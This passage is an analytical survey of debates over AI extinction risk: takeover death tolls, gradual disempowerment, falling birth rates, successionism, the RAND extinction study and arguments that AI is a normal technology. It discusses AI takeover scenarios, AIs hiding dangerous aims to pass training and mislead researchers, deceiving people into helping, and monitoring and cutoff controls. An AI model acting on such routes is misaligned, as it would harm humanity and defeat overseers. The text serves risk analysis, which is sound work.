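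Even if the readers are right, their argument gives more reason to expect mass death than extinction. A virus that killed 90% of people would end most organised resistance. Greenblatt asks how much an AI would gain by killing 90% instead of 30%, and it would presumably gain even less by hunting down the last survivors on remote islands. He also guesses that a large nuclear war, which one reader proposed as the quickest route to a takeover, would kill fewer than a quarter of people.

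### Levin's split between few deaths and extinction

John Clark Levin, who responded to Greenblatt in 2026, doubts that an AI would stop partway. His estimates cover what happens overall, including the possibility that no takeover occurs:

| Outcome | Levin's estimate |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1% of people die | 63% |
| Between 1% and 99% die | 8% |
| Extinction, or a tiny remnant kept in zoo-like conditions | 29% |

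If AI does take over, he expects about 89% of people to die on average, compared with Greenblatt's 50%.

Levin thinks people would fight back if an AI began boiling the oceans, so either they would defeat it early or it would exterminate them to end the threat. For an AI to kill billions by accident and spare the rest, it would have to care about people just enough to take control without bloodshed, but too little to mind the deaths that followed.

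Levin also expects defences to fail all at once. Hospitals limit deaths in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, after which the death toll can rise more than tenfold. An army can protect civilians from massacre until the enemy defeats it. A superintelligence might soon be able to kill humanity many times over, so few combinations of ability and intention would result in it killing about half. Levin compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

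The comparison is loose, as he says. Everyone on an airliner is in the same crash, but people are spread across a planet. Past plagues have also killed large parts of a population and then ended. His point about failing defences is more convincing, because modern cities depend on power and supplies that could all stop together.

Levin's last reason challenges both sides of the argument about what an AI would gain or lose by killing people. He observes that when today's AI systems defy people, they have usually slipped into a deluded or openly malicious persona. A superintelligence that went wrong in the same way might destroy humanity despite great harm to itself, without calculating how many galaxies it would lose from a month's delay.

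Levin's 63% for outcomes with few deaths appears to cover cases in which AI never takes over, not cases in which it takes over and spares most people. His 89% comes out almost exactly if takeovers account for only the other two rows of the table and outcomes in the middle row kill half of humanity on average: (29 + 4) ÷ 37 ≈ 89%. On this reading, he is much closer to Yudkowsky and Soares than to Greenblatt on what a takeover would do, although his top category includes some outcomes with survivors.

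### For whom the difference matters

Greenblatt thinks people should make mostly the same decisions whether a takeover would kill 25% or 90% of people on average, and whether it would carry a 10% or 90% chance of extinction. With a 20% chance of a takeover, an average person's risk of dying in one is 5% at the lower death rate and 18% at the higher, and either risk would justify an enormous effort at prevention. In both cases, the survivors would lose control of the future. Levin agrees that the difference matters little for most worldviews.

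This seems right for someone deciding whether to work on preventing a takeover, but less clearly right for people who care mainly about whether they and their families live. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* argued that most people are in the second group and care much less about who controls distant galaxies. Soares suspects they would change their minds on reflection.

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only the interests of people already alive. In its simplest model, they live 40 more years on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 if it arrives safely and cures ageing. Building it immediately would therefore lengthen their lives on average as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%.

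For someone who thinks a takeover is 98% likely and would kill everyone, building superintelligence offers 28 years of life on average, which is worse than the 40 expected without it. If half of humanity survives the takeover and lives out a normal span, the average rises to about 48 years, and building it becomes the better choice. At a 20% chance of takeover, the simple model favours building it whether everyone dies in a takeover or half survive. But Bostrom also models waiting for safety research to make progress, and in that model a higher risk of death generally justifies a longer wait. For someone who accepts his approach, it therefore matters whether a takeover would kill a quarter of people or nearly all of them, even if the chance of a takeover is modest.

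Greenblatt mentions that some measures could reduce deaths during an AI takeover even if they didn't prevent it. Which measures would help depends on how people would die. Better defences against pandemics are an obvious candidate if most people would die in the struggle for control, but they would do little for people whom an AI later killed by wrecking the climate. If Levin is right, defences that fall slightly short may save hardly anyone.

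The difference also matters to people who warn the public. The same commenter on Soares's essay compared predictions of near-certain death to telling people that a missed emissions target will soon kill everyone on Earth. People frightened by such a claim have reason to feel misled if they later learn that it was exaggerated, even if the real danger was serious. Yudkowsky and Soares defend their bluntness in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* by extending their comparison with a friend about to drink poison. They say a brilliant doctor might save the friend's life but leave them paralysed from the neck down, and they see no need to mention this before shouting a warning. That defence is fair if survival under AI is as improbable as they believe, but on Greenblatt's figures some people survive in about three takeovers out of four.

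## The view that humanity could dwindle or be replaced over generations

People could also lose control of the future by handing it over a little at a time, without any AI takeover. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that this could happen even if every AI system did what its designers intended and none made a sudden leap in ability.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that societies treat people as well as they do partly because institutions depend on them. Voters, customers and protesters influence institutions deliberately, but people also have influence because companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread through people who believe them and pass them on. The researchers expect AI to remove much of that dependence, and with it much of the pressure on institutions to serve human interests.

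### How people could lose influence

Most people have economic influence because they earn and spend wages. Suppose a furniture company replaces its carpenters, and later its managers, with AI. A rival that keeps its human staff has higher costs, so it must also switch to AI or go out of business. As this spreads, wages become a smaller share of income, and companies have less reason to make what workers want to buy. They might mainly build chips, power stations and robots to sell to one another. Shareholders could stay rich for a while, but if they insisted on making the decisions themselves, their companies could fall behind those that left decisions to AI.

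A government funded by income tax has good reason to keep its people healthy, educated and employed. It would have less reason if most of its revenue came from a few AI companies. Governments also depend on officials and soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders, whereas automated police would not. Elections could continue, but a government that ignored the result would have less to fear.

Oil states offer a rough comparison, since their governments also depend little on taxing workers. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits but little say in politics, while Norway remains a democracy. So a government that doesn't need its people's taxes may or may not deny them power, and it may still support them. The comparison probably understates the danger from AI, because oil states still need human soldiers and civil servants.

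Culture has so far depended on people too. A custom could last only if people adopted it and taught it to others, so one that killed all its followers would have died with them. AI systems can write, recommend and respond to material with no person involved. They can also test many versions of a message on people and keep whichever holds their attention, whether or not it benefits them.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, provides some evidence of harm to individuals. It looks for cases in which an assistant could leave users with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgements that are not authentically their own. Merely deferring to an AI does not count. The study treats gradual disempowerment as a more permanent and structural problem. It is harder for people to opt out of an economy or a government that runs on AI than to stop using a chatbot that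 has misled them about their marriage.

People normally use one of these systems to correct another. Voters can make governments restrain companies, and a newspaper can expose a corrupt government. Kulveit and colleagues fear that all three would drift in the same direction at once. People without wages would have less money for political campaigns, governments that no longer needed their taxes would do less to protect their jobs, and AI-made propaganda would make it harder for them to organise. The paper proposes some ways to slow the process but says nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping it.

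In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such accounts show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Drawing on the historian Alex Roland, Jedlička argues that technology creates options but people decide whether to take them. Those decisions depend on what people expect as well as on what AI has already done, just as a rumour can lead depositors to withdraw their money from a sound bank. Fear of losing control could therefore lead to strikes, bans or political upheaval long before any control was lost.

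The prospect of resistance is a good reason to doubt forecasts that simply extend present trends, but a weaker reason to expect a good outcome, because resistance has to succeed in many countries at once. A country that banned AI managers might lose trade or a war to one that did not. Jedlička also expects conflict to make the future less predictable, which could increase or reduce the danger.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

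In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) describes another slow route to disaster, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse. Kasirzadeh calls this risk *accumulative*. A *decisive* risk instead comes from an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. The usual example is a superintelligence that seizes the world's resources.

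Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, faked videos have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. None of these problems could end civilisation on its own. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. A healthier society might have repaired the grid and recovered, but in this one financial markets crash, people who no longer trust any news source riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

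The trouble builds up slowly in this scenario, but the collapse is fast. Gradual disempowerment need not involve a collapse, and the power stations could keep working throughout. The two accounts also call for different precautions. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of regulators who watch particular sectors and share warnings, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. The network might detect a dangerously fragile electricity grid, but it would be less useful against a transfer of power that every sector regarded as an improvement.

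Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak became a global emergency within months. This makes a worldwide collapse more plausible than it was in Roman times. But it doesn't show that everyone would die, since the people who depend least on global trade would lose least if it stopped. An unrecoverable collapse would meet her definition even if some people survived.

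### From powerlessness to extinction

Groups can lose power without dying out. European aristocrats lost much of their influence because of industrialisation, but they still have descendants. Kulveit and colleagues argue that disempowerment could nevertheless lead to extinction, because human flourishing takes substantial resources that a permanently powerless humanity might not be able to keep.

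Humanity could dwindle by losing its farmland, for example. Farming occupies more than a third of the world's land, and companies could take it over for data centres or, as in Critch and Tsimerman's story, solar panels. People without wages could not outbid them, and governments that no longer needed people might not protect their farms. Greenblatt's hope that an AI would give up a tiny share of its resources to spare humanity is less reassuring here, because there may be no single AI that could make that choice. Any company that left farmland alone could fall behind its competitors.

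Still, machines can run in deserts and at sea, where few people live. If the economy became hundreds of times larger, a very small tax could feed everyone. The economic argument makes it plausible that many people would become destitute, but gives much less reason to believe that every community would be left without enough land to feed itself.

Humanity could also disappear if people had too few children, even while they were rich and well fed. The evidence for the present trend is much better in this case. In low-mortality countries, women need to average about 2.1 children for one generation to replace the last, and the worldwide figure is slightly higher because more children die young. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate that the world average has fallen to about 2.2 or less, probably below replacement for the first time in history. According to Red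 Star News (2026), a Chinese outlet, they expect the population to peak at 9 billion in 2056, whereas the United Nations projected a peak of 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

AI did not start the decline in birth rates. Geruso and Spears (2023), in *With a Whimper*, point out that births per woman have been falling in France since the 1700s, and that annual births worldwide peaked in 2014, long before chatbots were widely used. But AI might make the decline worse. *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates?*, an article from the Institute for Family Studies, speculates that young people could lose jobs and status, and that AI companions could replace real partners.

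AI could also remove a reason to reverse the decline. Geruso and Spears expect a shrinking population to produce fewer inventions and lower living standards, which might eventually persuade governments to act. If AI did the work, people could grow richer even as their numbers fell. *Low Total Fertility in Simple Economic Systems* (2024) explores this possibility in simulations where wealth and falling births reinforce each other until the population is so small that chance fluctuations wipe it out. The deliberately simple model shows that prosperity need not stop a decline, but it doesn't establish that real families would keep responding to wealth in the same way for centuries.

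### How long extinction through low births would take

Suppose 8 billion people have a fixed average of *f* children per woman, and replacement takes 2.1. Each generation is then *f* ÷ 2.1 times the size of the last, so after *n* generations the population is:

8 billion × (*f* ÷ 2.1)ⁿ

At 1.5 children per woman, roughly the present European rate, each generation is about 71% as large as the one before. The population falls below 1 billion after seven generations, or about 200 years if a generation lasts 30 years. It takes 68 generations to fall below one person. Other birth rates give very different dates:

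| Children per woman | Generations until fewer than 10,000 people remain | Generations until nobody remains | Approximate years until nobody remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 89 | 148 | 4,400 |
| 1.5 | 41 | 68 | 2,000 |
| 1.2 | 25 | 41 | 1,200 |
| 0.6 | 11 | 19 | 600 |

The formula ignores people's ages, which delay the start of the decline because today's children have yet to become parents. More detailed models give similar results. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2024) finds that at 1.2 children per woman, the world would have 1 billion people in 2340 and half as many by 2380. That is a halving in about 40 years, compared with about 37 in the formula. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) assumes 1.35 children per woman, and its projected population falls to 10,000 by about the year 3000. The paper calls this the "extinction threshold", though it is not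 yet extinction.

In *Human Extinction*, Swanson and Tayman (2025) give the much earlier date of 2394. They assume that the birth rate keeps falling by 7.5% every five years, as their measure of it did between 2019 and 2024. At that rate, a world average of 2.3 children per woman would fall to about 0.5 after a century. By 2284, when their projection has nobody under 20 left, it would be about 0.04, or one child for every 25 women. Nothing in the present trend makes a figure that extreme likely. They calculate that even if all births had stopped in 2024, the last people would have lived until 2134.

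Geruso and Spears find that in the 27 countries with good records where women's average number of lifetime births has fallen below 1.9, it has never risen above 2 again. They also cite a forecast that gives a 90% chance of worldwide births still being below replacement in 2300. But Quiggin (2025), in *If something can't go on forever, it will stop*, notes that a fall to zero follows only if births stay below replacement indefinitely. A commenter on the forum post *How do longtermists respond to "With a Whimper"?* similarly objects to projecting a recent trend for many times longer than it has lasted. The record from the 27 countries covers only a few generations of low births, whereas extinction at 1.5 children per woman would take 68 generations.

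Humanity could still survive if birth rates recovered later, but with a smaller population than today's. Spears and colleagues calculate that if birth rates began to return to replacement level in 2125, the population would settle at about 8 billion. A delay of 50 years would leave it at 2 to 4 billion.

Some groups might keep having many children while everyone else has few. The economist Robin Hanson expects insular religious groups such as the Amish to become dominant this way. Geruso and Spears are doubtful, because birth rates are falling in such groups too and many children leave them. They cite simulations in which a minority with persistently high birth rates would take about seven centuries to have a major effect on the world's population. That is too slow to prevent a steep decline, but it may be soon enough to prevent extinction, since the formula still leaves about 3 million people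 after 700 years at 1.5 children per woman.

Technology could also interrupt the decline. Artificial wombs and robot nannies might make it much easier to have children, and a cure for ageing would greatly reduce the births needed to keep the population steady. Geruso and Spears mention the first two but doubt that anyone should count on them arriving in time.

They worry mainly that a small population could succumb to a disaster that a larger one would survive. They do not expect low births alone to shrink humanity to a last couple with one child. The worry is reasonable, but humans probably numbered only a few million before they began farming, and they survived for tens of thousands of years. There is strong evidence for a long decline, but low births alone would cause extinction only if nothing interrupted that decline for a thousand years or more.

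### Those who would welcome successors

Some people who expect AI or altered humans to replace us do not regard this as a disaster. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, which would inherit our culture instead of our genes and could take it much further than we could. His later book *Robot* suggested that people could live comfortably for a time on the wealth that machines produced. Moravec thought we should not feel we had failed if machines outlived and surpassed us, just as parents do not usually feel that way when their children do.

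Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks AI succession is inevitable. He reasons that no single authority can decide for all of humanity, that researchers will eventually understand intelligence and build minds that exceed our own, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He wants people to prepare for succession and take pride in it, and sees no good reason to keep greater minds subservient.

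Hanson compares AI with the descendants we would have without it. Over many generations, culture and biology would change them until their values seemed strange or even repellent to us, and they too would replace people like us. Most people accept this without trying to stop it. In his 2023 essay *Most AI Fear Is Future Fear*, Hanson argues that AIs are also our descendants, because humans make them and train them on human writing. In his view, someone who fears only the artificial descendants has to explain why they are worse.

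The main objection is that successors might not inherit anything that makes human lives worth living. Children are born with much the same capacity for love, pain and curiosity as their parents, however different their opinions. But developers can train a machine to write movingly about grief without knowing whether it feels anything. Bostrom has imagined a future full of technological marvels but with no one conscious to enjoy them, which he compares to a Disneyland with no children. Moravec's comparison with parents assumes this will not happen. Sutton argues that succession will come, but even if he is right, it does not follow that succession will be good.

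Another objection is that the people being replaced may not want it. Parents choose to have children and normally hope that their grandchildren will have children too. If everyone freely chose to have none and left the world to machines, nobody would have lost anything against their will. But if most people wanted human descendants and could no longer afford to raise them, the same fall in population would be much closer to dispossession. Hanson answers that past generations never agreed to their successors either. This is fair, but those successors were nearly always the children of people in the generation before.

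### Whether replacement over centuries is extinction

If machines replaced humanity and the last human died peacefully in the year 3000, humanity would be extinct, even if the machines preserved human culture.

Altered descendants are a harder case. Suppose parents edited their children's genes a little in each generation for 5,000 years, until the descendants could no longer have children with people like us. Biologists might then classify them as a new species, and *Homo sapiens* would have disappeared. But every child would have resembled its parents closely, and nobody could point to the last human. Palaeontologists call it *pseudoextinction* when a species vanishes from the record but its line of descent continues.

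Whether such a change would be an existential catastrophe depends partly on the definition. Kasirzadeh counts human extinction as one, but also quotes a wider definition from Bostrom, which refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life". Under Bostrom's definition, human extinction would not automatically count if thriving AI descendants replaced us, because intelligent life from Earth would continue. It would still count if the successors' future were permanently and drastically worse than what might have been, which depends partly on the disputed question of whether their lives would have any value.

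### Whether AI would be the cause

If AI released a virus that killed everyone within a month, most people would readily call AI the cause. If humanity died out after centuries of falling births, the cause would be much less clear. AI would probably have been involved in almost every part of life during that time, so it would have contributed to nearly any outcome, including humanity's survival, had it survived. Asking whether humanity would have died out without AI is therefore a more useful test than asking whether AI contributed.

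Suppose the birth rate would have stayed at 1.5 children per woman without AI, but AI companions reduced it to 1.2. By the simple formula, extinction would come after about 1,200 years instead of 2,000. AI would have hastened it, but humanity would have died out in either case.

Suppose that, without AI, a shortage of workers in 2200 would have forced governments to make raising children much easier, and births would have recovered. Instead, AI fills the empty jobs, governments do nothing, and the decline continues until nobody is left. AI makes the difference between survival and extinction in this case, even though births began to fall long before it existed and no machine harmed anyone. Nobody could tell from population figures alone whether births would have recovered without AI.

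The cause would be easier to identify if people starved because AI-run companies had bought their farmland. Even then, legislators would have allowed the sales and shareholders would have profited from them. Kasirzadeh's scenario is similarly complicated, because the cyberattack destroys civilisation only after years of other damage, some of it caused by people's decisions about surveillance, trade and welfare. Anyone who forecasts extinction "from AI" over several centuries therefore needs to say whether AI must be the main cause, or whether it is enough that people would have survived without it.

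## The view that extinction this century is very unlikely

Low birth rates cannot end humanity by 2100 because many of today's children will still be alive then. So extinction this century would require something that kills everyone.

Most people who think extinction this century is very unlikely accept that AI could do enormous harm. They doubt that it could kill all eight billion people across every continent, that every safeguard would fail in turn, or that AI could transform the world before society had time to respond. They also mean different things by "very unlikely". Lambert thinks extinction isn't worth discussing, whereas a blogger who puts the risk from misaligned AI at 2.6% finds that figure alarming.

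### Whether AI could kill everyone

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, a research institute best known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. The study examines whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. The lead author, Michael Vermeer (2025), explains in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he and his co-authors did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

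The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They looked for counterexamples involving nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the planet.

Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would most likely survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter.

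The result for disease was less clear. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the researchers could not determine whether an engineered pandemic was a likely extinction risk, and quotes their conclusion that they "cannot rule out the possibility". The main obstacle to extinction is that an AI would have to reach every community, including those that isolated themselves.

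The team concluded that people could survive ordinary climate change, if necessary by moving towards the poles. But someone who deliberately released far more potent greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The study calls this "a true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of its hypothesis. The researchers were surer that this threat could kill everyone than they were about any other, but the study describes AI's role in such a scheme as unclear, and the scheme might not need AI at all.

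Vermeer argues that an AI could cause human extinction only if it aimed to do so, gained control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuaded people to help while hiding what it was doing, and kept running after the people who maintained it were dead. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally, and concludes that killing everyone would be very hard for AI but not impossible.

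The study gives no probability, and "very hard" does not imply one. A task that no human organisation could manage might be well within a superintelligence's reach, or beyond it too.

The first requirement also depends on which threats the researchers chose to examine. They found that extinction in those three cases would not be plausible unless somebody intended it. But Yudkowsky, Soares and Greenblatt worry most that people would die as a side effect of industrial expansion by an AI that already controlled the world. The RAND study therefore gives good reason to doubt that AI could easily exterminate humanity by the means the study examined, but much less reason to think that people could survive such an expansion.

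### How many survivors would be enough

Suppose a disease killed 99.99% of the world's 8.2 billion people. The number left would be:

8,200,000,000 × 0.0001 = 820,000

Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. A disease would have to kill about 99.99996% of humanity to leave only 3,000 people.

Nobody knows the minimum number of survivors needed to avoid extinction, which would depend on where they lived and what they could do, but genetics gives a rough guide. In each generation, a population with *N* breeding adults loses about 1/(2*N*) of its genetic variation, because some variants happen not to be passed on. With 50 breeding adults, the loss is 1% per generation, and inbreeding soon becomes a problem. With 500, the loss is 0.1%, which new mutations may roughly replace.

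Even smaller groups have sometimes recovered. Fewer than 30 people settled on Pitcairn Island in the South Pacific in 1790, and by 1856 the island had nearly 200 inhabitants. But they had fertile land and a mild climate, and a bad drought or epidemic in the early years might have killed them all.

By these standards, the population of 10,000 that *The Great Filter hypothesis* treats as its extinction threshold could well recover, but much would depend on where the people were. If a disease killed 99.99% of people at random, a town of 10,000 would have one survivor on average, who would have to find others before starting a family. Several thousand people on a remote island that the disease never reached would still have their neighbours, boats and farms. Most survivors of a very deadly pandemic would probably be in places like that, because isolation would have protected them.

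A population large enough to recover could still die out first. The RAND researchers warn, in a passage quoted by The Sociable, that survivors would be "far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe". *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 scholarly review, notes that the Earth has been through cataclysms that might wipe out humans if they happened now. Such events are rare enough that survivors would probably have many generations to recover, unless the cause of the first disaster remained.

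### Survivors and an AI with time to continue

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, makes this objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). Conquerors rarely need to kill a whole population to control it. The Netherlands surrendered in May 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the country's roughly 9 million inhabitants. An AI might likewise take power after killing very few people, and could then cause extinction by any means and over any period it chose.

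The German occupation of the Netherlands illustrates that control makes extermination much easier for a ruler who wants it, but does not make a ruler want it. Most of the population survived because the occupiers wanted to rule and exploit the country. But they also murdered about three quarters of its Jews, which they could not have done without first controlling the country.

One reader of the Observatory's reply complained that it unfairly changed the question, since RAND had deliberately asked only about techniques that could kill everyone. That complaint seems unjustified, because a study of whether AI could cause extinction should consider an AI that no longer faces resistance. Another reader made a stronger objection by asking for a concrete example of what an AI would do. The Observatory thinks it is futile to guess which methods a superintelligence would choose, so it can only argue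 that one would work by pointing to how much more capable than humans the AI would be.

In the discussion, a defender of the reply added that an AI in control would be in no hurry and would have billions of years to carry out its plans. This supports the claim that AI could cause extinction eventually, but not that it will do so by 2100. For that, the AI would have to take power, want people dead or be indifferent to their deaths, and kill everyone, all in about 74 years. An AI that took power in 2040 and cared nothing for people would have ample time. One that took power in 2090, or saw little reason to hunt down the inhabitants of remote islands, might not kill everyone by 2100.

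RAND's findings suggest some precautions that would be worth taking regardless of the risk from AI. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, tighter limits on the most potent greenhouse gases and better surveillance for pandemics, along with research on AI safety. He opposes halting AI development because people care about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. The Observatory regards that as an irresponsible "wait and see" approach. Here they disagree mostly about how much benefit people should give up to avoid a danger that neither side can measure.

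### Multiplying the steps

Extinction could also be unlikely because so much has to go wrong first. Suppose it requires five things: people build superintelligence, ordinary training leaves it with dangerous aims, further research fails to correct them, nobody stops the AI after an early warning, and it is able to kill everyone. If each has a 90% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is:

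0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 59%

Somebody can think every step towards extinction is likely and still expect humanity to survive. If extinction requires five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones happen, the chance of all five is about 33%. At 50% each, it is about 3%.

A philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog used this reasoning in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He gave these chances that each possible safeguard would prevent disaster if all the earlier ones had failed:

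| Safeguard | Chance that it works | Chance of disaster if no later safeguard works |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Roughly today's training methods make them safe | 70% | 27% |
| Further alignment research makes them safe | 70% | 8.1% |
| People shut AI down after a near miss | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI cannot kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 2.6% |

The final 2.6% covers more than extinction this century. It includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose power, so Bentham's Bulldog's probability of extinction by this route must be lower. It also has no end date. When Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, asked about the first row, Bentham's Bulldog said he meant any time until the very distant future. He gives about another 8% to catastrophes in which people use AI to kill or disempower humanity, which brings his total to about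 10%. Like Harms, he wants the world to do much more about the danger.

Harms replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that the calculation is an example of what Yudkowsky calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*. A person can make almost any event look unlikely by splitting it into enough stages and giving each a moderate probability. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one fully accounts for the earlier stages having happened.

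Bentham's Bulldog states that each of his figures assumes the earlier safeguards have failed, but Harms objects that his reasons for the figures do not make that assumption. For example, Bentham's Bulldog hopes to catch dangerous plans by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and he counts this in favour of both the second safeguard and the third. But the third figure assumes that today's methods, including checks of this kind, have already failed to make the AI safe.

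The failures could also share a cause. An AI that had learned to hide its aims might pass its training, mislead the researchers trying to correct it and avoid any near miss that would alarm the public. Suppose that, once ordinary training had failed, further research had a 70% chance of failing too, instead of 30%. With the other figures unchanged, the chance of disaster would rise from 2.6% to about 6%. If the chance that nobody shut the AI down also rose from 40% to 70%, the chance of disaster would be about 11%. These figures are only illustrative, but the result depends heavily on judgements about what would happen after the first safeguards had failed.

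Some of Harms's other criticisms are weaker. He spent much of his reply attacking the idea that training on human feedback could make AI safe. A reader pointed out that Bentham's Bulldog had probably meant current methods in general, and Harms conceded that much of that section might "fall flat".

Harms also shows that the same method can produce a high chance of doom. If humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each year of the next century, its chance of surviving all hundred years is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, which makes the chance of doom 63%. He does not believe this calculation either, because anyone who had lived safely alongside superintelligence for 60 years would have good reason to be more confident about the 61st.

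Another reader defended the optimists' arithmetic by arguing that any one step going right would prevent extinction. But one step may itself require several things to go right. Harms argues that for a near miss to save humanity, the AI must do something frightening, and people must notice, act together, win, and then keep the technology banned more or less permanently. The incidents of summer 2026 did not lead to a shutdown, but they don't refute Bentham's Bulldog, who expects a near miss worse than the Chernobyl disaster to prompt one.

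### More than one route

The five safeguards cover only one kind of catastrophe. Scribner reports that experts generally worry about two kinds, loss of control over AI and its use as a weapon. Harms adds that even if nearly all superintelligent systems were safe, a single one that wanted power might hold humanity hostage. He also mentions gradual disempowerment and dangers that nobody has thought of.

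Several unlikely routes can add up to a substantial risk. If there were five independent ones, each with a 2.6% chance, the chance that at least one led to disaster would be:

1 − 0.974⁵ ≈ 12%

The sum is smaller if the routes overlap, as they probably do. A world that controlled AI well enough to prevent a takeover might also be better at stopping terrorists from using it.

RAND's findings reduce the total further for extinction in particular, because most of these routes would leave survivors. A terrorist group that killed billions of people would still need a way to reach the rest, and might well have lost the laboratories and transport it depended on. Having many routes is therefore a stronger reason to expect a global catastrophe or the loss of human control than to expect extinction by 2100.

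### Whether capability becomes power

Both calculations largely leave out how an AI would get from solving problems to running laboratories, factories or armies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this transition will take decades. They also count electricity as a normal technology, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant.

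"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes inventing a method from building useful products with it, and both from the slow process in which people and organisations change how they work. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely affected productivity figures. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they rearranged their buildings, machines and workers around production lines.

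Progress is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but took more than two decades because companies could not safely let them learn from unlimited mistakes on real roads. An AI tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

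These delays matter for extinction risk because they give people time to decide how much power an AI gets. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sufficiently capable AI to gain power whatever people do, so they think survival depends on its aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop AI systems from gaining that much power. Developers can give each system only the access its task requires, monitor what it does and cut it off automatically if it behaves strangely, much as stock exchanges halt trading during a crash. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to want such controls because badly controlled AI makes too many costly errors.

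Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that an AI with disastrous aims would gain much power. They argue that nobody would put a robot in charge of a factory if it had broken traffic laws when its owner sent it to buy paper clips. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a capable AI could behave well until it no longer needed to. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and think developers can use AI to help solve it by looking for signs of deceit inside other systems. METR's doubts about Anthropic's risk assessment suggest that developers had not yet solved this problem in 2026.

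Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that it may turn out to be zero once researchers know more. The risk from the asteroid YR4 was similar. Early in 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either on course to do so or not, and further measurements settled the matter. This uncertainty is a good reason to do research on misalignment, but until someone has done it, the risk may also turn out to be large.

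Narayanan and Kapoor's essay makes a weaker claim than some sceptics need. It describes what they consider the median outcome, which leaves room for much worse ones. Someone could agree that gradual change is the most likely future and still put the chance of catastrophe at 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor offer no probability because they think nobody has a sound basis for one. They also leave out military AI, including the danger of war between automated armies.

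### Whether society can keep up

The Navier–Stokes solution and METR's review of AI research at Anthropic suggest that AI has advanced very quickly since the essay appeared. Critics argue that such progress leaves society far less time to adapt than the comparison with electricity implies.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept much of this. They call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they think that how fast people and organisations change will determine how fast society is transformed. An AI might design a drug in an afternoon, for instance, but clinical trials would still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, had already argued that their position would hold even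 if AI improved itself, because many of the limits on its power are external.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between open-ended tasks and tasks whose results are easy to check, on which AI has improved rapidly. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. The distinction supports the sceptics, because taking over the world is an extremely open-ended task that an AI could not practise thousands of times. Breaking into a computer system is easier to check, though, since an attempt either succeeds or fails. The experiment also tested only the agents of 2026, and the researchers plan to repeat it as models improve.

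One of the original essay's predictions already looks doubtful. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests, reasoning that humans are already close to the limit of what anyone can do at such tasks. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (oliviahelens, 2026) argues that these predictions have failed or soon will. Persuasion matters more for extinction, because one of RAND's four requirements is the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping. If AI became far better at this than any human, human supervision would be a much weaker protection.

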